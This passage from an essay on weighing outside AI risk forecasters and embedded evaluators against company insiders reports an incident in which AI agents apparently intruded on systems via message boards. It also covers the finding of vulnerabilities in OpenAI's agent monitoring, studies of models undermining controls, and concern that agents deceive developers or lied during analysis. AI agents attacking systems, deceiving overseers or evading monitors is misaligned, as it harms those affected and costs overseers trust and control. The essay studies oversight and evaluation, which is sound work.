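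The investigators' understanding changed as their access improved. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the team ended up making three visits. For the first two, it worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, a sample bound to make agents look more like intruders than they were overall. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The team then traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders, which suggested that agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. It expanded and revised its report significantly after returning. If the team had stopped after two days, it would have published a less reliable account and been unable to tell how unreliable it was.

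The report is frank about what remained out of reach:

- The investigators could not put questions to the main model involved. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves.
- The agreed scope left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.
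- They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They made errors that took some time to catch, and the investigators could not rule out that they had lied.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Six days were enough to establish much of what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. The cause would matter more to anyone estimating the danger of the next model.

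METR and Redwood were conducting a third assessment at the same time, which they published in October. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe it in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They spent July 21 to August 11 at OpenAI, where they had access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could interfere with the monitoring. They again found new vulnerabilities. The exercise did not cover the changes OpenAI was already making to the system.

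OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators have not verified the patches. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently. Giving weight to the evaluators therefore partly means trusting their judgment about things they cannot publish.

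### Assessments since October 2026

Both companies have since started longer assessments, after public pledges by their chief executives. On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. METR continues to review Anthropic's written risk reports, and in October and November it published reviews of two sections of the August report.

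In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. METR will examine alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models while they are in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may also publish the conditions and limits of its work.

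This gives Apollo far more time than it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the access is narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the program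 and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

The limits on conversation may keep evaluators from hearing employees' concerns. According to Charnock and colleagues, employees may tell on-site evaluators more in informal conversation than through formal channels, possibly including concerns they have not raised with management. The paper treats this as a risk to the company's confidential information, but evaluators could learn a lot from such concerns. Employees are less likely to mention them if the company has to be told first. Evaluators also depend on the developer for permission to return, which might make them reluctant to complain about these limits.

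### Which questions need access

Someone who wants to know whether a particular safeguard works needs a great deal of access. Embedded evaluators have published results on the monitoring systems of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both. They found them because they could study the actual systems and question the people who built them. A forecaster without such access can only reason from similar cases. These two cases probably justify some doubt when a company claims its own monitoring has no serious gaps, but nobody can work out from them whether a third system has a flaw that matters, or how bad it is.

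The same goes for the danger of a particular release. The panel in the opening example could estimate the overall risk from AI without seeing the company's model. To estimate how much the release would add to that risk, the panel would need to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

Forecasting how fast capabilities will grow takes some access. Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and that companies' internal models are three months ahead of their public ones. The internal models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2 to the power of 3/4), so an outsider who looks only at public models will badly underestimate what exists today. This disadvantage matters less for longer forecasts. Tasks 64 times as long are six doublings away, which takes 24 months at this pace but 36 months if each doubling takes six months. Uncertainty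 about the pace can therefore change the forecast by a year, compared with three months from not seeing the internal models. Insiders have a bigger advantage if they know of a new training method that will change the pace.

Forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 may require little inside access. The answer depends on whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, whether competition makes companies careless, and how governments respond. The main arguments on these questions are public, and an AI company has no special knowledge of what governments will do in 2050. Many forecasters have not considered all the public evidence. The median expert on the panel spent less than an hour on a survey, so more time might improve these forecasts as much as more documents would.

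Internal evidence arguably bears on the long-range question too. If agents already deceive their developers in training, and attempts to train this out keep failing, then controlling much more capable systems will probably be difficult. Insiders would be the first to see the deception and the failed fixes. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident had surprised her, and called it a major warning shot. She studies AI risk professionally, so evidence from inside a company can evidently surprise even a well-informed outsider.

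Such evidence does matter, but it would have to be very strong to account for the gap between the company and the panel. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent if progress is rapid, or odds of 1 to 9, while the company put it at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. To move from the panel's estimate to its own, the company would need private evidence that was 11 times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one. Good test results for one model are much weaker evidence than that, because today's models could easily pass their tests in either world. Evidence twice as likely in one world as in the other would move the panel's estimate from 10 percent to about 5 percent or about 18 percent, depending on which world it favored.

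Important evidence also tends to come out eventually. The public heard about the message boards roughly three months after agents began using them. That delay could ruin a decision about a release in June, but it makes little difference to a forecast for 2100. The bigger worry is evidence that never comes out, particularly about whether companies can reliably correct bad behavior through training, a question the investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover.

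Embedded assessments could show how much inside evidence matters. A company could ask the assessors to estimate the long-range risk when they arrive and again when they leave. If the estimates barely change, the company can no longer dismiss a panel's long-range forecast just because its members have never been inside.

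## Whether outsiders are less biased than people inside AI companies

Better access would make outsiders better informed, but an evaluator who needs a company's permission to enter its offices has a reason to stay on good terms with it. One argument for listening to outsiders is that they have no stake in a reassuring answer. The strength of that argument depends on how incentives distort estimates and which incentives outsiders have.

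### Three kinds of distortion

People can report estimates they do not believe. A manager who privately puts the risk of a release at 5 percent may tell the board 1 percent. People can also come to believe what suits them. An engineer who owns shares in the company may sincerely estimate the risk at 1 percent because she scrutinizes alarming evidence more than reassuring evidence. Finally, a company can choose what to investigate, so the evidence may be skewed even if everybody reasons carefully and reports honestly.

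Selective investigation can mislead people badly without anyone telling a lie. Suppose a safeguard is as likely as not to have a serious flaw. A thorough test would catch the flaw 80 percent of the time and a quick test 20 percent of the time, and neither gives false alarms. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 percent to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17 percent.

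If the quick test finds nothing, the chance falls only to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44 percent.

If a company runs a quick test and truthfully reports that it found no flaw, anyone who assumes the test was thorough will be far too confident that there is none.

Being outside the company reduces some of these distortions more than others. Someone with no salary or shares at stake has no financial reason to misreport in the company's favor, or to convince themselves of a comfortable belief about its products. But when an evaluator studies only what the company provides, the company still chooses what gets investigated. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no money from OpenAI, yet the agreed scope left out how the behavior arose in training. Forecasters who work from published test results are limited by the same kind of selection, often without knowing what the company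 left out.

Misreporting is probably the easiest of the three to reduce without bringing in outsiders. Employees can answer anonymous surveys, and the law can protect those who speak up. Bommasani and colleagues list whistleblower protections among the main ways to make the industry more transparent. Neither measure helps with wishful belief, because the engineer in the example would still answer 1 percent in an anonymous survey.

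Wishful thinking also has almost no consequences for most people who engage in it. One employee's private estimate rarely changes what the company does, and an outside forecaster loses very little by being wrong about 2100. A chief executive's estimate can decide whether the company considers a model safe to release. That gives the executive more reason to get it right, but the executive also has much more money at stake.

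### Sponsored studies of drugs and devices

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how a financial stake affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 60 percent of the other studies reached favorable conclusions, about 80 percent of the manufacturers' studies would have.

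The reviewers also found that the sponsored studies were no less careful by the usual standards. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments randomly, and somewhat better at blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often.

Part of the gap may not be a distortion, because manufacturers may test more promising products. But they may also compare a new drug with a weak alternative, give patients too low a dose of the competing drug, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. A reader cannot detect these choices by checking how well researchers carried out the published studies.

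AI companies similarly decide which safety tests to run on their own models, how hard to try to bring out dangerous behavior, and which results to publish. But drug makers have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a new drug, and many have to register their trials in advance. AI companies mostly have more freedom, so the distortion in their published results could be larger than in medicine.

The figure of 1.27 does not apply directly to AI companies, though. It concerns whether treatments work, while an AI company's safety tests are about harm, and the review included too few studies of harms to determine whether sponsorship affected their results. The studies were also meant to persuade regulators and doctors. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs an accurate answer for itself, since its own staff would be among the victims of a catastrophe. The drug evidence is therefore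 a better guide to how far people should trust a company's announcements than to how far its leaders should trust their own beliefs.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Cochrane review cannot show how much of the gap the sponsors caused, because sponsors were not randomly assigned to drug studies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that addresses more directly who should choose and pay an assessor. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

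The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

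Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they emitted.

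Auditors under the old system were outsiders in that they had no share in the plants they audited and no role in running them, but this did not make their reports honest. The trial showed that changing the terms on which outsiders work can change what they report. Because it changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central fund, the repeated measurements or the bonuses.

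AI evaluators' working conditions resemble the old system in some ways. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. A company can choose its evaluators and decline to invite them back. Refusing payment, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, removes only one of the pressures that the auditors in Gujarat faced.

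AI evaluators are probably less likely to report outright falsehoods than the auditors in Gujarat, who sold a routine service to the plants. METR and Apollo publish under their own names, and would probably lose donors, staff and influence if people caught them inventing results. They have also published criticism of the companies that let them in, which the Gujarat auditors seldom did under the old system. AI evaluators are more likely to soften a criticism or agree not to ask a question than to invent a result.

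Copying the Gujarat reforms in AI would be difficult. Random assignment needs a fair number of qualified evaluators, and few organizations can currently assess a frontier model. Repeating measurements would also be harder, since nobody can remeasure a 3 percent chance of catastrophe the way a second engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions. A second team could still repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests, or read a random sample of the same transcripts and see whether it reaches the same conclusions.

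Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. A government-approved non-profit, modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat trial most directly supports changing how auditors are paid and preventing companies from choosing a friendly auditor. It did not test whether disclosing a conflict of interest makes anyone more accurate.

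### Which way insiders lean

People who own shares in an AI company benefit financially if it can release its models on schedule, which gives them a motive to believe the models are safe. Competition strengthens this motive, because when a rival is about to launch something similar, it is convenient to believe that one more release adds little risk. That belief is sometimes true, so an outsider cannot dismiss it just because it is convenient.

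Marketing creates a different pressure, because a company that is raising money benefits if investors think its models will soon do most human work. The Forecasting Research Institute collected some predictions that company leaders made in 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Elon Musk of xAI put the chance that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 at about 100 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, with a range of five to ten years.

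AI with such abilities could do much more damage than today's if it escaped control or criminals got hold of it, so people who believe these predictions should rate the risk higher than people who don't. Company leaders also make predictions that are bad publicity for their products, at least among the public. In May 2025, for example, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

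The two pressures can cancel out. One way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe is to multiply the chance that extremely capable AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose an unbiased person would put these at 50 percent and 4 percent, for a total risk of 2 percent. An insider who has absorbed both the company's marketing and its confidence in its safeguards might say 80 percent and 2.5 percent, which also gives 2 percent even though both estimates are wrong. A company should therefore ask its staff for the two estimates separately, especially since the second matters more for deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

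Not everyone who works at an AI company plays down the risks. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A slower pace would delay the revenue that their employers and their own shares depend on, and signing also carried some risk at work. Financial interest alone would not lead people to sign, so the letter is evidence that many insiders either resist the pressure to give low estimates of risk or were already worried when they joined the industry.

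The letter cannot show what the average insider believes. Signing is voluntary, so the signatories are likely to be more concerned than their colleagues, and the number of signatures does not show what share of the workforce agrees. Signatories who support a slower pace may also disagree about the risk. One might think the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent, and another might think it is 1 percent but consider that too high. Leading companies also have a selfish reason to favor a common pace, since it could protect their lead, although this gives an individual engineer little reason to sign.

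These incentives suggest which insider statements deserve more trust. If an employee says that a safeguard doesn't work, and that news would lower the value of their shares, financial interest is an unlikely explanation. The same employee's claim that the safeguard works may well be true, but somebody who wanted it to be true would be expected to say so too. The incentives don't justify a fixed correction, such as doubling every insider's estimate of the risk.

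### What outsiders stand to gain

Evaluators who depend on a developer for access may understate the flaws they find. Suppose they find a serious flaw in 30 out of 100 assessments, but describe it so gently in 10 of those that readers overlook it. Readers will then see 80 reports as favorable, and 10 of those (12.5 percent) will involve a serious flaw. The 20 reports that readers see as critical all describe real flaws. A developer that dismissed critical reports on the grounds that evaluators want attention, but accepted favorable ones at face value, would reject 20 accurate reports and be misled by 10 others.

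Confidentiality terms that allow redactions can give the public and other developers too favorable a picture, but the company that commissioned the work still sees everything the evaluators wrote. OpenAI, for example, could redact the public summary of METR and Redwood's review of its monitoring, but it received the full report. For the commissioning company, the bigger concern is that evaluators may leave things out because they hope to be invited back.

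Developers often have a good reason to see a report before publication, because they can correct mistakes about how their systems work and remove details that would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against influence over the conclusions. It can be hard to tell a factual correction from an attempt to influence the conclusions. For example, changing "the monitor failed" to "the monitor failed under test conditions" may correct an error, but it may also make a serious finding sound harmless.

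Evaluators also have an interest in more evaluation. The contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and a company that works on insurance for AI. The paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, and that companies and donors fund research on auditing. Organizations like these would gain work and influence from those changes, so they are not disinterested, although they are well placed to know what audits can find and their recommendations may be right.

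Philanthropic funding may push researchers toward alarm, because those who want another grant from a donor worried about AI have a reason to find the subject worrying, or at least important. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded both LEAP and the large survey of economic forecasts described in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Yet the economists in that survey expected fairly ordinary economic growth, even though they thought AI would improve considerably. That would be an odd result if the researchers had tailored their findings to a funder worried about AI, but it does not rule out subtler effects, such as which researchers get funding.

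Outsiders gain attention by taking extreme views in either direction. A professor who predicts disaster can get on television, and so can one who calls the whole subject hype. This incentive affects forecasting panels less because they report medians, and no single member becomes famous for the panel's answer.

Outsiders can also raise false alarms with little harm to themselves. Suppose that missing a disaster would harm society 99 times as much as needlessly delaying a safe model. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 percent, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). A critic who feels only a tenth of the harm from delay, but the full harm from a disaster, would recommend delay above about 0.1 percent. An executive who feels the harm from delay five times as strongly as society does would recommend it only above about 5 percent. If both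 believed the chance was 2 percent, the critic would still call for a delay that the executive opposes.

This difference in what each side stands to lose need not affect anyone's probability estimates. A company can avoid much of the problem by asking outsiders how likely a harm is and, separately, what they think the company should do. Some bias will remain, because a critic who wants a delay may exaggerate the danger to get one. Critics have some reason to protect their reputations by not exaggerating, but only if people eventually learn whether the alarm was false, which they may never do if the company delays the release.

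### Company staff and outsiders on the same questions

Reasoning about incentives shows which biases to look for but not how large they are. A more direct test is to ask company staff and outsiders the same questions and compare their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared LEAP's four groups of experts using its first three surveys, which covered AI's progress, its use in science, and its effects on work and society. It compared the groups in pairs on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold the institute used. The excess of 12 is hard to interpret because the same people answered many related questions, so the comparisons overlap.

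The institute concluded that the groups do not differ systematically, and the industry group could not have stood out much. Four groups form six pairs, three of which include industry, so about 204 of the 408 comparisons involve it. Even if all 32 significant differences were among these, industry staff would have differed significantly from another group in only 16 percent of those comparisons.

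However, the comparison could easily miss a bias among people at the top companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at the five leading ones. Suppose those 20 were more optimistic about progress by a full standard deviation, which is a large difference, and the other 56 were like everyone else. The industry average would rise by only 20/76, or 0.26 standard deviations. With two groups of 76 people, a difference must be at least about 0.45 standard deviations for a simple comparison of averages to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A smaller difference might be detectable if it recurred across dozens of questions, but usually not from a single question.

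Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It was much more demanding than LEAP's, taking eight hours on average, and asked about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Participants gave overall forecasts and said what they would expect if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

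The sample included 27 people from the AI industry. For most of the analysis, the researchers grouped them with 25 AI policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Group | People | Average chance of rapid progress | Middle half of answers | Median annual growth around 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (27 industry, 25 policy) | 52 | 16.1% | 5–20% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 69 | 14.0% | 6.7–20% | 3.5% |
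| Superforecasters | 38 | 12.6% | 5–15% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 18.1% | 5–25% | 4.5% |

The three professional groups' average estimates of the chance of rapid progress are within 3.5 percentage points of each other, while the middle half of the AI experts' estimates spans 15 points. The public, which has no product to sell, gave the highest average. The groups were even closer in their overall forecasts of economic growth up to 2030, with every median at 2.4 or 2.5 percent a year. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them.

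Combining the industry staff with policy researchers could hide a difference between the two groups. If the 27 industry staff averaged 20 percent and the 25 policy researchers averaged 12 percent, the combined average would still be about 16 percent, but the industry staff would be clearly more confident of rapid progress than the economists, who gave 14 percent. The combined average would also be about 16 percent if the policy researchers averaged 14 percent and the industry staff about 18 percent. Because the combined figure is consistent with either case, it is weak evidence that working for an AI company makes no difference.

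The largest gap in the table is in expected growth around 2050 if progress is rapid. The median AI expert expected 5.3 percent a year and the median economist 3.5 percent. In the same scenario, the AI experts also expected more unemployment than the economists did (8 percent compared with 6 percent) and a lower income for the median household ($95,000 compared with $100,000). They expected bigger effects in general, including bad ones, so a wish to make AI look good does not explain their answers very well, though a wish to make it look powerful might.

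In February 2026, LEAP gave a shorter version of the survey to a separate group of computer scientists, most of whom work at universities or research institutes. Their median forecast for growth in the rapid scenario was 5.5 percent, compared with 6 percent for LEAP's combined group of industry and policy experts and 4 percent for its economists. Technical knowledge, or thinking about AI all day, could therefore explain much of the gap between the industry and policy experts and the economists, even if financial interest in AI companies played no part.

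The repeat survey also shows how much such figures depend on whom researchers recruit and when. The median AI expert gave rapid progress a 15 percent chance in the original survey and 23 percent in LEAP's. The median rose from 10 to 20 percent among economists and from 10 to 15 percent among superforecasters. The answers differed about as much between surveys as between professions within the same survey. The two projects share a funder and several researchers, so they are not fully independent checks on each other.

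Recruitment is a particular problem for the industry sample. Karger and colleagues sent up to 2,209 invitations to people in the AI industry, counting some people twice, and 30 completed the survey. That is a little over 1 percent, compared with about 5 percent for policy researchers. Most of the industry invitations went to staff of heavily funded private AI companies, some of which only build tools on top of other companies' models. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers to make them more representative, but not the industry staff's. They warn that the smaller groups' results describe only the people who took part. Employees who were willing to spend eight hours on an outside survey for $100 an hour may think differently from their colleagues.

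### From forecasts of progress to estimates of risk

Even a perfect sample of employees wouldn't settle whether they are biased, because these surveys mainly cover how fast AI will improve and how it will affect science, work and the economy. If marketing distorted employees' beliefs, the distortion should show up in these forecasts, and so far there is little sign of it. A wish to keep releasing models would have more effect on other questions, such as whether a particular safeguard works or how likely a company is to lose control of its agents. Employees can be realistic about how quickly AI will improve and still be too confident that their own employer can handle it.

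The closest evidence on risk is the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of human extinction or disempowerment. But that question was about AI in general. An employee might honestly estimate a 5 percent risk from AI worldwide, yet give too low an estimate, such as 0.01 percent, for the model their company plans to release next month.

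Agreement between insiders and outsiders also does not show that either group is unbiased. Economists who study AI, policy researchers, evaluators and company staff all benefit if AI turns out to be important, because it brings them funding, readers and jobs. The general public has less to gain, and in LEAP's first three surveys it expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts. The experts may know more, but if they share a tendency to exaggerate, a developer could not detect it by comparing groups of experts or remove it by averaging their forecasts.

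The clearest difference is between LEAP's panel and company leaders. The average expert on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance by 2030, while several leaders described comparable abilities as likely or nearly certain by then. The median expert expected white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2 percent by 2030. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expected unemployment of 6 percent in 2030 even with rapid progress, well below the 10 to 20 percent Amodei warned of.

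The leaders and the panel were answering different questions. Leaders speak in public, to investors and customers among others, and the institute picked out their boldest statements, while panel members answer a fixed question in private. The leaders may be promoting their companies, or they may have founded or joined AI companies because they already expected fast progress. They may also know something the panel doesn't, although senior technical staff would know much of it too, and the forecasts of the panel's industry members did not stand out from the rest. Surveys of employees cannot settle which explanation is right for the leaders, who decide whether to release a model.

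## When less bias makes up for less information

Nobody has measured how biased the leaders of AI companies are, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give outsiders without knowing how much to trust its own judgment. There is a strong argument for giving outsiders no weight at all, even if they are careful and have nothing to gain.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast the chance of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should answer 25 percent. Someone who has seen the first toss come up heads should answer 50 percent, and should keep that answer after hearing the 25 percent forecast, because the other person has no information that they lack.

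A developer might claim to be in the same position. Its staff have read the same papers and benchmark results as the panel, and have also seen the company's internal tests. If they have all the panel's evidence and more, and reason well from it, the panel's 10 percent adds nothing to their 1 percent. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) recounts a related proof about well-calibrated forecasters, meaning those for whom events they call 10 percent likely happen 10 percent of the time. A fixed weighted average of two such forecasts wastes some information unless one forecaster knows everything the other knows. In that case, the less informed forecaster should get no weight.

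The argument fails if outsiders have evidence that the developer lacks. An evaluator that has tested several companies' models in confidence may know about failures that no single company has seen, and a generalist forecaster may know better than an engineer how often governments have acted on earlier warnings. It also fails if the developer reasons badly, for example because its leaders never read the report that matters or put too much faith in one reassuring test. Finally, the developer may be biased, and extra evidence helps biased people less because they interpret it the way they want to.

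Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's proof that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's estimates and rationality. If the panel trusted the company's reasoning, it would move toward 1 percent on hearing that figure, even without seeing the tests. If it stays at 10 percent, then somebody is reasoning badly, the two sides started from different beliefs, or the panel does not trust the company, but we cannot tell from the proof which.

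### One insider and one outsider

The value of an outsider's lack of bias depends on how noisy the outsider's estimates are. Bias and noise are easier to compare when estimates are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The company's 1 percent is −4.6 in log-odds, and the panel's 10 percent is −2.2. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds, and subtracting 0.7 roughly halves them.

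An estimate's error is its distance from what an ideal reasoner with everybody's evidence would say. If a person's errors consist of a constant bias plus random noise that averages zero, the average squared error is

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance is the average square of the noise. Suppose the insider has bias b and noise with variance s², while the outsider is unbiased, with independent noise of variance t². If the developer gives the outsider weight w and the insider the rest, the combined estimate has a mean squared error of

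(1 − w)²(s² + b²) + w²t².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the outsider:

w = (s² + b²) / (s² + b² + t²).

The insider's squared bias counts in the outsider's favor exactly as much as the same amount of noise would.

Suppose an insider's noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 and their bias is −0.7, which halves the odds of a catastrophe. An outsider is unbiased, but their noise has a standard deviation of 1.2. The insider's mean squared error is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13 and the outsider's is 1.44, so the insider is still more accurate. Yet the outsider should get a weight of 1.13/2.57, or 0.44. If the insider were unbiased, the outsider's weight would be 0.64/2.08, or 0.31.

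If the company estimated 1 percent and treated the panel's 10 percent as the estimate of one such outsider, giving it a weight of 0.44 would raise the company's estimate to 2.8 percent, and a weight of 0.31 would raise it to 2.1 percent.

The exact weight matters little, so a developer has little reason to spend months debating whether outsiders deserve 0.3 or 0.5. With the best weight, the combined estimate has an error of 0.63. With equal weights, the error is 0.64, and with a weight of 0.31, calculated without accounting for the insider's bias, it is 0.68. Any weight between zero and 0.88 gives a smaller error than ignoring the outsider, which gives 1.13.

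### Twenty-five people on each side

Companies and panels can both average many people's judgments, but averaging affects noise and bias differently. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analyzed geopolitical forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* and found that simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce bias only if people's individual biases are at least partly independent. Staff who own shares in the same company are probably biased in the same direction.

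If 25 insiders share the bias of −0.7 but have independent noise, their average has an error of 0.49 + 0.64/25, or 0.52. Almost all of that is bias, so asking a thousand insiders would barely reduce it. The average of 25 outsiders with independent noise has an error of only 1.44/25, or 0.06, even though individual outsiders are less accurate than individual insiders.

This depends heavily on their errors being independent. If each pair of outsiders has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n outsiders has an error of

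t² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Correlation between outsiders' errors | Error of 25 outsiders' average | Best weight on the outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.31 |

The two groups tie when the correlation between outsiders' errors is about 0.33. At 0.5, half of each outsider's error variance, or 0.72, comes from an error that all the outsiders make, perhaps because none of them has seen the companies' internal tests. Adding panelists cannot remove this error. A shared bias of 0.85 would do the same damage, since 0.85² is also 0.72. A company therefore cannot assume that a large panel is accurate just because its members have no stake in the answer.

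Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, describe the same problem by calculating the smaller number of independent sources that would be as informative as a set of dependent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 25 outsiders are as informative as 1.9 independent outsiders, and an infinitely large panel would be as informative as two.

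Real forecasters' errors can be correlated more strongly than that. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States from 1968 to 2023. Averaging many forecasts reduced the mean squared error to about 80 percent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60 percent for inflation, with little benefit beyond five forecasters. In the formula, those limits correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6. Part of this correlation comes from shocks that no one could have predicted, such as the pandemic, so the figures overstate the effect of the forecasters' own blind spots. But forecasters who follow the same published statistics will tend to make the same mistakes. So will people who forecast AI progress from the same benchmarks, and their past underestimates suggest that they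 have already done so.

Some shared error arises because the average gives too much weight to evidence that everyone has. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a correction. Each panelist gives a forecast and also guesses the average forecast of the others, and the corrected estimate is three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess. If panelists give 10 percent on average but expect the others to average 8 percent, the correction yields 14 percent, because the panelists seem to have private reasons for concern that the simple average dilutes. No such formula can recover evidence that none of the panelists has, so the company would have to share more information with them to fill that gap.

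The make-up of a group therefore matters more as the group grows. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the type whose members' errors overlap least. For example, suppose a company already has the 25 insiders and can ask one more person. Another insider would reduce the error from 0.516 to 0.515. An outsider, given a weight of 0.26, would reduce it to 0.38, even if less accurate than any of the insiders. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, similarly conclude that the best person to add is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', although they also weigh that difference against skill.

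### Bias of unknown size

The example treats the insider's bias as known, but a developer that knew its bias was −0.7 could add 0.7 to its estimate. The weight of 0.44 is right only if the developer hasn't made that correction.

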